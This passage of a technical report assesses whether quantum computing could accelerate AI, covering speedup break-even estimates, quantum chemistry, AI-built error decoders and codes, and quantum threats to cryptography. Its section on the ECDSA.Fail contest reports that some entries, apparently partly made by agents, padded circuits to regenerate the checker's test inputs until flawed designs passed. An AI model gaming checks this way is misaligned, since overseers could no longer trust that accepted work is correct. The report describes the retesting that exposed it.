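Bitcoin mining is a good test because it is unusually well suited to quantum search. Miners look for an input to a fixed mathematical function that gives an output below a target value. The function is short, requires loading almost no data, and has no published practical shortcut. Even so, *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) calculates that classical hardware remains faster and cheaper. It also cites two later studies, one of Grover's algorithm and one of a codebreaking problem, whose findings on quadratic speedups match those of Babbush and colleagues.

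### Cubic and quartic speedups

A larger speedup changes the result completely. With a quartic speedup, a classical computer needs M⁴ evaluations where a quantum one needs M. Setting the running times equal gives M³ = R_c / R_q, so the break-even time is

T = (R_c / R_q)^(1/3) / R_q

In the same example, the cube root of 10¹⁰ is about 2,150, so at ten evaluations per second the quantum computer breaks even after about 215 seconds.

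| Speedup | Break-even against one AI chip | Break-even against 100,000 chips | Toffoli gates needed against one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 32 years | 3.2 million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Cubic | 2.8 hours | 37 days | 10⁹ |
| Quartic | 3.6 minutes | 2.8 hours | 2 × 10⁷ |

Competing against 100,000 chips instead of one multiplies the break-even time for a quartic speedup by only 46. IBM's planned Starling computer could perform 100 million gates, enough for the quartic example against one chip. The quadratic example would need a million times more gates than Starling offers. If each operation is a 16-bit multiplication, the quartic break-even times rise to about three days against one chip and 135 days against 100,000, which are long but not absurd.

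A practical quantum advantage for AI therefore depends more on an algorithm with a large enough speedup than on slightly better hardware, and such algorithms are rare. Kammerlander and colleagues set the same threshold for their compendium, but this isn't independent confirmation, since Babbush and Troyer both contributed to it. Hoefler and colleagues also cite a proof that the speedup for unstructured black-box problems can't exceed the fourth power, so any larger speedup has to exploit structure in the problem.

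### Speedups for the main steps of AI training

Gundlach and colleagues looked for quantum algorithms that could help with each step of developing an AI model. They assumed that a subroutine must finish within a month and a complete training run within a year, and they allowed for continued progress in superconducting hardware.

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time. The usual classical method needs about N³ steps to multiply two N × N matrices, while the quantum method needs about N² for a fixed precision. That saves a factor of N, so the matrices would need about 10¹³ rows to offset a 10¹³-fold slowdown. The matrices in Meta's Llama 3 405B model are about 16,000 wide. The quantum method also requires QRAM.

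Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. Comparing every pair among N tokens takes a number of operations proportional to N². If each token depends strongly on only a few others, a quantum algorithm can reduce this to about N^1.5. The saving is at most a factor of √N, or 1,000 for a text of a million tokens.

Grover's algorithm could in principle help to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers fix before training. The largest such search Gundlach and colleagues knew of tried several hundred combinations, but a quantum computer would need about 10²⁴ to have an advantage. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, includes many searches for the best action, but a quantum computer would have an advantage only with more than 10²⁰ options to choose from.

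The algorithms with exponential speedups are more promising in theory. One groups similar items in a dataset, which developers do to remove duplicates and select good training text. With 10¹³ tokens, an exponential speedup would outweigh any plausible slowdown, but the method requires QRAM and data that fall into clearly separated groups. The proposal to train wide neural networks with quantum linear algebra, described earlier, has similar requirements.

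They conclude that quantum computers will not have a meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two without a breakthrough. The forecast is least certain for algorithms with exponential speedups, because their effect depends on whether anyone can build QRAM and whether real datasets meet the algorithms' conditions, not on processor speed.

### What a partial speedup would be worth

Suppose someone does find a quantum algorithm for one step of AI training. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole. If the step takes up a share f of the running time and becomes s times faster, the overall gain is

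1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a tenth of the work runs ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 1.10. If that tenth took no time, the speedup would be 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A quantum computer, however fast, could not exceed that limit without taking over more of the work.

If AI compute grows fivefold a year, ordinary growth takes ln G / ln 5 years to match a G-fold gain.

| Share of the work that becomes free | Largest possible gain | Equivalent at 5× growth a year | Equivalent at 2.5× growth a year |
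|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01× | 2 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 1.11× | 3.4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 2× | 5 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 10× | 17 months | 2.5 years |

Making a tenth of the work free would therefore bring each future level of training compute forward by about three and a half weeks, without changing the growth rate. The saving could still be worth paying for. Anthropic is currently spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, so cutting a tenth would save about $4 billion a year, minus the cost of the quantum computers.

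A tenth is a generous assumption, because so much of the work is matrix multiplication. However, EPRI's *Quantum Computing and AI Infrastructure*, a planning note from an electricity research institute, projects that AI-related computing infrastructure will be about 90% GPUs and about 10% quantum in the long term. The note gives no calculation for this split. Its quantum share also includes molecular simulation for drug discovery, which is not part of training an AI model, and post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers.

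### Energy use

Some supporters expect quantum computers to reduce the electricity that AI consumes. *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, lists energy efficiency as one of the two main ways quantum computing could strengthen AI, but acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated this at scale.

The energy a computation uses is power multiplied by time, so a low-power machine saves no energy if it takes too long. The estimate for Mythos above assumes 300 megawatts for 200,000 H100 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, each operation uses 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules. If an entire quantum computer, including its refrigerators, control electronics and decoders, also used only 1.5 kilowatts and ran 10⁵ Toffoli gates per second, each gate would use 0.015 joules, ten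 billion times as much as an operation on the chip.

The break-even calculation shows when fewer steps can make up for this. Adding classical chips doesn't change the energy comparison, because 100,000 chips use the same total energy as one and finish the job 100,000 times sooner. If the quantum computer used 150 kilowatts, 100 times as much as one chip, a quadratic speedup would save energy only on problems that take the quantum computer more than 3,200 years to solve. With a quartic speedup, the threshold would be 17 minutes. Babbush and colleagues expected their conclusion about quadratic speedups to hold for energy as well as time.

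Quantum computers could save a great deal of energy on some problems. Simulating the chain of 100 particles in two hours instead of 100 years would use about 440,000 times less energy if both computers used the same power. But this saving applies to physics simulations, which account for little of AI's electricity use.

The OECD article also describes "quantum-inspired" compression, which shrinks language models using tensor networks, a method physicists developed to simulate quantum systems. It reports that some researchers have cut memory and computing needs by a factor of 10 to 100, often with a modest loss of accuracy. These savings are available today, but they come from software that runs on classical chips.

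EPRI expects GPU data centres to remain the main infrastructure for AI until at least mid-century, and it expects quantum facilities to add very little to electricity demand.

### What AI forecasters assume

Most forecasts of AI progress give quantum computing no role. Epoch AI attributes the growth of training compute to more chips, better chips and longer training runs, none of which involves quantum hardware, and expects these trends to continue through 2030. According to the OECD article, experts do not expect widespread commercial use of quantum machine learning within the next decade.

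Forecasts about quantum computing are more reliable for some tasks than for others. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) describes a tool that combines company roadmaps with estimates of quantum and classical speed. Its predictions for factoring change little when the assumptions vary, because a quantum computer with enough qubits would immediately be able to factor numbers that no classical computer can. Its predictions for Grover's search depend heavily on hardware speed and problem size. AI training is more like search in this respect, so knowing when a large quantum computer will arrive does little to predict when it would help AI.

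Leaving quantum computing out of forecasts of AI compute to about 2030 seems justified. For it to matter by then, someone would have to find a new algorithm and build a machine that can run it at a useful size, all within a few years. Leaving it out is harder to justify for the 2030s and later, because that assumes nobody will find a suitable algorithm.

### How these forecasts could be wrong

Forecasters can only evaluate algorithms that exist, and theorists have had no large error-corrected quantum computer to test new ones on. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that working machines might speed up the discovery of algorithms. The break-even calculation would not cover a method that worked well in practice but had no proof, because nobody would know in advance how its running time grows.

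AI could also find the algorithm, because it could test far more ideas for quantum algorithms than the small community of specialists has managed. Mathematicians already use AI in their research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution.

The most plausible target would be a task with little input data, a short answer and a very large search in between. Planning in a simulated environment may be an example, because a short program can describe the rules while the number of possible plans is enormous. If such a task had structure that allowed a quartic speedup, the quantum computer in the example above could overtake 100,000 chips within hours. No published algorithm does this for a task that matters to AI developers.

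But AI systems can look for classical algorithms too, and any they found would run immediately on millions of existing chips. Some would probably remove quantum advantages, as Tang's algorithm for recommendations did. Quantum speedups also have proven limits, such as the bound on unstructured search. Kammerlander and colleagues report that starting from an important practical problem and looking for a quantum algorithm to solve it seldom succeeds, because few such problems have the necessary mathematical structure. They recommend starting from known quantum speedups and looking for uses. For AI, that would mean redesigning models around the tasks quantum computers do well.

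Gundlach and colleagues also consider a slowdown in classical hardware, since GPU progress may stall in the 2030s. A stall would have less effect than one might expect. If classical chips stopped improving today and quantum speed doubled every year, the quadratic example would fall from 3.2 million years to 12 days in about 13 years instead of 19.

More logical qubits, lower error rates or another record in random circuit sampling should not by themselves change a forecast of AI compute, because none of them provides a faster way to train or run a model. The forecast should change if a published algorithm has a more than quadratic speedup on a step that takes up a large share of AI computing, and the speedup remains after counting the time to load the data and read out the result. It should also change if a quantum computer performs about a billion Toffoli gates per second, 10,000 times the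 rate in the example, because a quadratic speedup could then overtake 100,000 of today's chips in 12 days. For methods without a known running time, the evidence would have to be a test in which a quantum model beats a classical one of equal cost on ordinary text or images, by a margin that grows as both models get larger.

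## Simulated chemistry, training data and AI's help in building quantum computers

Unlike AI training, simulating chemistry combines a short input and a short answer with an enormous calculation in between. A quantum computer that simulated molecules well would not run neural networks any faster, but it could gradually affect AI through better materials for chips or training data for scientific models. Researchers already use AI to correct errors in quantum computers, tune their hardware and shorten their programs.

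### Why molecules suit a quantum computer

Each orbital in a molecule can hold two electrons of opposite spin. A quantum computer can use one qubit for each of the two places in an orbital, with 1 meaning that an electron occupies the place and 0 that it is empty. Electrons repel one another, so each electron's position depends on all the others, and the molecule's state is a superposition of many arrangements.

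The standard test case is the iron-molybdenum cofactor (FeMoco), a cluster of metal and sulphur atoms inside nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The larger of its two common models has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, so 152 qubits can hold its state. The electrons can have more than 10³⁵ arrangements, far too many for a classical computer to store an amplitude for each. The input to the calculation is only a few million numbers, which describe how strongly electrons in different orbitals interact.

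Chemists usually want a molecule's ground-state energy, the lowest energy it can have. A state with a definite energy changes over time only in its phase, which turns at a rate proportional to the energy. In a method called phase estimation, the quantum computer prepares an approximate ground state, applies the molecule's evolution for a superposition of durations, and reads off the rate with a Fourier transform, much as HHL finds eigenvalues. If the starting state combines several energies, each run returns one of them at random, with a probability equal to its weight. If the ground state has a weight of 20%, the computer needs five runs on average to see the lowest energy once.

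Chemists aim to calculate energies to within 1 kilocalorie per mole, a standard called "chemical accuracy", because an error of that size changes a predicted reaction rate at room temperature about fivefold. In hartrees, the usual unit for such calculations, the limit is 0.0016. FeMoco's total energy in this model is about −22,140 hartrees, so chemical accuracy requires a precision of one part in 14 million.

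### What a FeMoco calculation would take

One run of phase estimation on the 76-orbital model takes 1,459 logical qubits and 999 million Toffoli gates, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). IBM's Starling, with 200 logical qubits, would be far too small. IBM's Blue Jay, planned for 2033 or later with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates, would be just large enough.

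The number of physical qubits needed depends on the error-correcting code. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) reduces it for the smaller, 54-orbital model by packing idle logical qubits more tightly. The densest storage holds up to 4.5 times as many logical qubits as ordinary surface-code patches in the same space. Access to this storage is slow, so the program moves qubits into ordinary patches to compute with them. The estimate assumes hardware with a suppression factor Λ of about 12, compared with Willow's 2.14, and a decoder that responds in 10 microseconds, compared with 63 in Google's real-time test. The paper also infers the error rate of the densest storage from simpler simulations rather than simulating it in full.

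Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, estimated that far smaller machines would be enough. A cat qubit stores its state in the oscillations of a superconducting circuit. Adding energy to the oscillation makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the energy. The error-correcting code then has to correct only phase flips, which takes many fewer qubits than correcting both kinds of error.

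| Estimate | Model | Physical qubits | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier surface-code design | 54 orbitals | 3.2 million | 3 hours |
| Low and colleagues, smallest machine | 54 orbitals | 89,000 | under a month |
| Low and colleagues, fewest qubit-hours | 54 orbitals | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 orbitals | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 orbitals | 7,462 | 3.3 days |

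Most of Kroell's team works at Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits. Their figures ignore bit flips, which is safe only if the physical bit-flip rate is around 10⁻¹⁶. Another layer of error correction would allow a rate of 10⁻¹¹ but increase the 54-orbital machine to about 12,000 qubits. Although the molecule's data are small, loading them and applying them as rotations takes about 70% of the running time in the design with the fewest qubits.

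### The classical calculation of January 2026

FeMoco became a benchmark partly because researchers thought it might be out of reach for classical computers. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the ground-state energy of its 76-orbital model classically in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. They realized that the molecule has many competing low-energy states, each fairly simple, and that the hard part is finding the right one. They generated 78,750 starting configurations, ranked them with a fast approximate method, kept 840 for a more accurate method, and applied the most demanding methods to only a few.

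They then estimated the energy with two methods. Coupled cluster theory starts from one simple configuration and adds corrections for electrons that move in pairs, threes and fours. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) represents the state as a chain of tables that can hold a limited amount of entanglement, and larger tables make it more accurate. Neither calculation could reach the exact answer, so the team extrapolated both. The two results differed by about 0.6 kilocalories per mole, and the team's conservative estimate of the error is 1.25, close to chemical accuracy.

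At the Frontier supercomputer's full theoretical speed, these calculations would take less than a minute, compared with a recent estimate of 8.6 hours on a quantum computer. The DMRG work actually took 2.8 million processor-core hours. Extrapolation also does not guarantee a limit on the error, and the best DMRG energy without extrapolation was almost 9 kilocalories per mole too high. Zhai and colleagues estimate that reaching chemical accuracy without extrapolation would take 22.9 hours on Frontier.

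Low and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether such classical methods will stay practical for larger molecules, and that phase estimation comes with guarantees those methods lack. That is a fair argument for building the machine, but it no longer depends on FeMoco. Kroell and colleagues use the molecule only to compare designs, not as an example of quantum advantage. Classical methods had already handled the 54-orbital model in 2019, so the 89,000-qubit estimate is for a calculation that does not need a quantum computer.

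Kammerlander and colleagues still list ground-state energies among the problems that lack concrete hard examples. Once researchers find molecules on which a quantum algorithm beats the best classical methods, they must also show that simulating some of those molecules answers an open scientific question or helps develop a technology.

### From a simulated molecule to a more capable AI system

One run of phase estimation gives one energy for one arrangement of atoms. To understand a catalyst or design a material, chemists need energies for many arrangements. Zhai and colleagues describe the ground-state energy as only the starting point for explaining how nitrogenase works. The table lists the steps from a single energy to better hardware for AI. The figures in its last three rows are rough and based on ordinary practice in materials research.

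| Step | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Build a machine large enough for FeMoco | 2033 or later on IBM's roadmap |
| Calculate 1,000 energies at 8.6 hours each | about a year on one machine |
| Train a chemistry model and screen candidate materials | weeks to months |
| Make and test the best candidates | months to years |
| Put a new material into mass production | often ten years or more |

Better chips would therefore be unlikely to arrive by this route before the 2040s. If chip performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, it would rise about 54-fold in ten years anyway. A new material might help sustain that trend when existing ones reach their limits. Better batteries or superconductors would affect AI even less directly, mainly through the supply of electricity.

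Training data could have an effect sooner, because using it doesn't require building a factory. Chemists already train neural networks on energies from classical calculations to predict the forces between atoms. They also use machine learning to improve density functional theory, a fast method that estimates a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons. Spiropulu and Neven point out that such models can be only as accurate as their training data, and that classical data are least accurate where many electrons strongly influence one another. A few thousand accurate results from quantum computers could improve predictions for millions of molecules that no quantum computer has simulated.

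FeMoco shows both the need for such data and the competition from classical methods. Density functional calculations on it give different answers depending on which approximate formula the chemist picks. Zhai and colleagues propose to fix this by training models on their own classical results, which they can start doing now. Quantum data would be worth waiting for only for molecules where methods like theirs fail.

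The case for quantum data is stronger for systems that change over time. Spiropulu and Neven give the example of a fast particle slowing down in the fuel of a fusion reactor. Laboratory experiments at the right temperature and pressure last a few nanoseconds at most, so they yield little training data, but studies suggest that a quantum computer could simulate the process. Their proposal to interpret magnetic resonance data, mentioned earlier, could also provide distances between atoms in proteins where other methods struggle. Scientists took fifty years to assemble the protein structures used to train AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction system. Data of this kind would make AI models better at particular sciences, but there is no evident reason it would improve their general reasoning or programming.

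### Learning directly from quantum data

Some data begin as quantum states. An incoming particle or field can alter the state of a quantum sensor's qubits, and a quantum computer could process that state before anyone measures it. Researchers at Google, Caltech, Harvard and other institutions tested this idea in an experiment published in 2022. Spiropulu and Neven report that a learner with a quantum processor needed exponentially fewer examples than one given only measurement results.

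The saving comes from measuring two copies of a quantum state together, which can be illustrated with a single qubit. Let Z be an ordinary measurement, counted as +1 for a result of 0 and −1 for a result of 1, and let X be the same measurement after a Hadamard gate. Measuring Z on a qubit destroys the information about X, so a conventional experiment has to divide its copies between the two measurements. A quantum computer that holds two copies can measure the product of their Z values and the product of their X values at once, because measuring one product does not disturb the other. The averages of these products are the squares of the averages of Z and X. For n qubits there are 4ⁿ properties of this kind, and a pair of copies gives information about all of them.

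This advantage is provable and does not depend on how fast classical computers become, since the missing information never reaches them. Its use is narrow, however, because text, images and computer code are already classical data. For scientific instruments, engineers still need sensors with entangled qubits and a way to transfer the sensors' states into a processor intact. Possible uses include searches for dark matter and detectors at future particle colliders.

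### Neural networks that decode errors

AI is already useful in building quantum computers. AlphaQubit, the family of neural decoders used for Willow's best results, predicts from the record of parity checks whether the logical qubit has flipped.

Senior and colleagues describe the second version, which keeps a list of numbers for each parity check. One type of layer updates each list as new results arrive, and transformer layers, like those in language models, share information between the lists for different parts of the grid. At the end, the network combines the lists into a single probability that an error has flipped the logical value.

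Training a neural decoder requires examples with known answers, and a simulator can produce many millions of them because it records the errors it inserts. The network trains first on small codes and short runs, then on larger codes and longer runs. To decode Willow, the team then trained it on simulated errors that matched the chip's measured behaviour, and finally on data from the chip itself. Those experiments start from a known state, so comparing that state with the final measurement gives the answer. A neural decoder trained this way can learn about correlated errors that simpler decoders treat as independent.

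The neural decoder raises Λ on Willow only modestly, from 2.04 with matching to 2.14, but this would save about 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit at a logical error rate of 10⁻¹². Starting from the same distance-7 error rate, reaching that target would take 8,977 physical qubits with matching and 7,937 with the neural decoder.

The version of AlphaQubit 2 that is fast enough for superconducting hardware at distance 11 makes about twice as many logical errors as the full version, which is fast enough for ions and neutral atoms. The full version also handles colour codes, relatives of the surface code that allow logical gates that use fewer resources but have been hard to decode quickly and accurately. The network was trained on runs of up to 168 cycles and stayed reliable for a million, with slightly more errors at the largest distances. These tests all used stored qubits, but a working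 computer must also decode during logical gates.

### Calibration and the search for better codes

The self-tuning software that lowered Willow's logical error rate by about 20% uses reinforcement learning and makes small random changes to all the control settings at once. Each parity check depends on only about 300 of the settings, so the software can work out which changes helped. In simulations with tens of thousands of settings, it learned as quickly as on small systems. The method also recovered good performance after the team scrambled the settings. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* credits it with a tenfold improvement in Google's experiment on cultivating T states.

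By the scaling formula, a 20% lower error rate at distance 7 corresponds to about 5% fewer physical errors. That would reduce the 7,937 physical qubits in the example above to about 6,960, a drop similar to the one from the decoder.

Researchers also use AI to look for new error-correcting codes. They have used reinforcement learning for this since at least 2019, according to the references in *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026), and now use language models too. In *Multi-agent discovery of practical quantum LDPC codes*, Qian and Li (2026) had AI agents write programs that generate codes. One of the resulting codes stores 18 logical qubits in 368 data qubits at distance 16. IBM's gross code stores 12 in 144 at distance 12, so the new code protects its logical qubits better but needs more data qubits for each one. The search allowed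 checks on up to ten qubits, which are harder to build than the gross code's six-qubit checks, and the published tests assumed that every check gives a correct reading.

AI can check quantum algorithms too. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used software agents to turn the mathematics of Shor's algorithm into proofs that a computer can verify. People checked whether the formal statements matched the scientific claims. The work confirms existing estimates without lowering them.

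### The ECDSA.Fail challenge

A public competition in 2026 showed unusually clearly how well people and AI agents can work together on a quantum design problem. It concerned one component of Shor's algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things. An elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation, here y² = x³ + 7 in arithmetic with remainders. Two points can be added by a rule to get a third, and a quantum attack has to apply this rule many times to points in superposition. Each addition involves dividing 256-bit numbers, which uses most of the gates.

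Google had found a more efficient circuit for point addition but worried that it might help attackers, so in March 2026 it published only a cryptographic proof that the circuit existed. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that withholding the circuit drew attention to the problem and led directly to the competition. About two months after Google's announcement, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published a similarly efficient circuit, having worked out the main idea from Google's earlier papers.

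*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest and its results. The score was the largest number of logical qubits in use at any time multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates executed, and lower scores were better.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting circuit, May 2026 | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
| Best on 26 July | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.496 billion |
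| Later entry | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.259 billion |

More than 100 participants and their agents cut the score by 86% in about eight weeks. Each accepted improvement was published with its source code so that others could build on it. A typical agent picked a circuit, proposed a change, tested it and recorded the result, whether or not the change worked.

An automatic checker ran every entry on 9,024 inputs, testing whether the circuit gave the correct sum, returned all temporary qubits to 0, and left no unwanted phase. The last two tests matter because leftover information or phases would spoil the interference in Shor's algorithm even if the sum was right. A classical computer could run these tests because the rules restricted use of the Hadamard gate, so the circuit never spread a test input into a superposition that the checker could not track.

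The checker derived its test inputs from the circuit itself, so nobody could know them before finishing a design. Participants could still add operations that did nothing except change the inputs, and try again until the circuit passed. A version of the best July circuit failed on about 0.19% of random inputs, giving it roughly a 1 in 30 million chance of passing 9,024 random tests. A computer could feasibly make enough attempts to find a set that it passed. Of 400 accepted entries that the team classified, 19 mainly searched for a luckier set of tests. Long and colleagues therefore retested a sample of entries on one shared set of 50,000 inputs. The success rates stayed close to 100%, so most of the improvement was real.

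Agents did much of the detailed work. In 244 of the 400 entries, the main change was to remove unnecessary operations or shorten arithmetic. The largest early advance came from people. Google researchers had devised a more compact way to do the division, and Schrottenloher adapted it to elliptic curves. The agents quickly implemented and refined his adaptation once his paper appeared, but they had not made that connection. A later advance, which took the circuit below a million Toffoli gates, came from a workflow in which an agent combined earlier ideas. There was no comparison group without AI, so nobody can say how much the agents contributed overall.

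### What the score leaves out

The score does not cover error correction, the layout of qubits on a chip or the factories that supply magic states. It also leaves out how many gates can run at the same time, so two circuits with equal scores could take very different times to run. The competition circuit adds a point that is available in advance on an ordinary computer, whereas the most efficient form of the attack selects that point in superposition. Long and colleagues built a version that can do this, with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates, 30% more than the competition circuit.

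A saving in this component carries over to a whole attack. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) calculate that point additions account for 99.3% of the Toffoli gates in a recent full design, and they used a circuit from the competition as the core of their own. Gidney adds that quantum programs share adders, multipliers and table look-ups, so methods that improve one circuit tend to improve others. Some of the gains could therefore apply to chemistry programs.

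### How much sooner useful machines could arrive

The 86% figure overstates the improvement on specialists' earlier work, because the starting circuit was far from the best. Google's most compact circuit used up to 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The 1,162-qubit version uses about 38% fewer gates than that, but almost as many qubits.

If the number of qubits that engineers can build doubles every year, a program that needs 1% fewer qubits becomes possible about five days earlier, and one that needs half as many becomes possible a year earlier. At that rate, the reduction for FeMoco from 3.2 million physical qubits to 89,000 would make that calculation possible about five years earlier, although each run would take weeks instead of hours. Better codes and programs can therefore matter a great deal, but mainly when they reduce the number of qubits needed.

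AI made rapid progress on ECDSA.Fail because a computer could score each idea automatically. Feedback on hardware is much slower because engineers have to make, cool and measure a chip before they learn whether a new coupler works. If it does, thousands of copies must then work on the same machine. The chips described earlier have around 100 qubits, while even the cat-qubit estimate for FeMoco calls for almost 7,000, with error rates that no large device has reached. AI can reduce the number of qubits a useful program needs and make better use of existing ones, but how soon such programs can run depends mostly on how quickly people can manufacture good qubits.

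## Codebreaking and the security of AI systems

Quantum computers could affect AI safety even without speeding up AI. On a large enough machine, Shor's algorithm breaks the public-key cryptography that AI companies use to protect model weights in transit, log in to servers and sign software. Researchers have sharply lowered their estimates of how large that machine must be. In 2026, AI systems also began to find new attacks on cryptography, some of which may not need a quantum computer.

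### Why public keys are vulnerable and symmetric encryption is not

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated before establish a shared secret. It also lets a software maker sign a file so that anyone can check its origin. Each user has a public key and a private key, and the system is secure only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one.

In RSA, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. A toy key might use 33 = 3 × 11. To encrypt the number 4, a sender cubes it and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The owner of the key raises 31 to the seventh power, again keeps the remainder, and gets 4 back. The factors give (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and the private exponent is 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can therefore work out the private key. A 2,048-bit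 RSA key (RSA-2048) uses a number with 617 digits, which Shor's algorithm would factor by finding a period, as described in the first section.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number k, and the public key is a point Q, the sum of k copies of a fixed point P. Finding k from P and Q is the discrete logarithm problem. Shor's algorithm puts all pairs of numbers (a, b) into superposition and computes the point aP + bQ for each. Because Q = kP, this point equals (a + bk)P, so increasing b by 1 and lowering a by k leaves it unchanged. If k is 3, for example, the pairs (6, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2) all give 6P. A Fourier transform detects this repeating pattern, and ordinary arithmetic then gives k.

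Once two computers have agreed on a secret, they encrypt the data with a symmetric cipher, usually AES, in which both sides hold the same key. AES has no known repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm could use. The best general quantum attack is Grover's search, which needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps to find a 128-bit key. A quantum computer that performed a thousand steps per second would take about 460 million years. A million such machines would still need 460,000 years, and a 256-bit key would take 2⁶⁴ times as many steps.

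### The falling estimates

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits and less than a week. Both estimates assume a surface code on a flat grid, a gate error rate of 0.1% and a cycle of error checks every microsecond. Better arithmetic and denser storage of logical qubits reduced the number of physical qubits without requiring better hardware.

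Two estimates from 2026 lower the number of qubits further by assuming different hardware. The Pinnacle architecture needs about 100,000 qubits because it uses quantum LDPC codes, which require longer connections between qubits. Alice & Bob estimates that 22,593 of its cat qubits could complete the computation in three days, again provided that bit flips are extremely rare.

Elliptic-curve keys are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA keys of similar classical strength, because they are much shorter. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking a 256-bit key takes at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On superconducting hardware with surface codes, this would take minutes and require fewer than 500,000 physical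 qubits, nearly a 20-fold reduction from earlier estimates.

The run time depends heavily on the decoder. At 10 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates in sequence take about 12 minutes. At the 93 microseconds calculated earlier from Google's real-time decoding test, they take 1.8 hours. The number of physical qubits also depends heavily on hardware quality. A 12-minute run on 1,200 logical qubits has almost 10¹² chances for a storage error, so the error rate has to be around 10⁻¹² per cycle. With physical qubits as good as Willow's in 2024, each logical qubit would need 7,937 physical ones, or 9.5 million in total.

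The smallest proposed machine uses neutral atoms. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, describe error-correcting codes that store logical qubits far more densely than surface codes do, including one that holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data atoms. The team, from Caltech and the company Oratomic, estimates that a machine with about 26,000 atoms would break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in 10 days. The smallest designs would take up to about a hundred times as long, or nearly three years.

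Atom-based machines are slow because they have to move the atoms and read them out. In the simplest version of the design, one Toffoli gate takes about 4d cycles of error checks, where d is the code distance. At distance 20 and one millisecond per cycle, each gate takes 80 milliseconds, and 70 million gates take 65 days. The 10-day figure depends on running many logical operations at the same time and on a one-millisecond cycle, although a recent experiment took several milliseconds per cycle.

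| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 100,000 | — |
| Alice & Bob, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3 days |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 atoms | 97 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
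| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 26,000 atoms | 10 days |

Public estimates of what is possible may soon become less reliable. Babbush and colleagues think it is now prudent to stop publishing the details of better attacks, and Google withheld its own circuits. Open work has continued anyway, for instance in the ECDSA.Fail contest.

### How far existing machines are from an attack

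No existing machine comes close to these requirements. The largest circuits on logical qubits have had a few thousand gates, while the elliptic-curve attack needs 70 million Toffoli gates. Cain and colleagues report fault-tolerant operations on up to 500 atoms. Another experiment held 6,100 atoms in place but did not compute with them. IBM's roadmap reaches the necessary size in 2033 or later, and IonQ's targets would allow an earlier date.

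Small demonstrations provide little evidence about this gap. Gidney has criticised the announcement that a quantum processor had "broken" a 15-bit elliptic-curve key. Such a key has only 32,768 possible values, and a laptop can check a guess almost instantly. If an experiment runs a circuit 20,000 times, turns each result into a guess and tests every guess on an ordinary computer, it would find the key about 46% of the time even if a random number generator replaced the quantum processor. For a 256-bit key, random guessing would essentially never work. Better evidence of progress would be a falling error rate for logical gates, or a long circuit that runs correctly without researchers discarding any runs.

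### What an attacker could do to an AI company

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (NSA, 2026). Companies copy model weights between data centres and cloud providers, and a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is a 2-terabyte file. If a company sends that file over a single connection with an elliptic-curve key exchange, an eavesdropper who records the traffic has to break only one key to read it.

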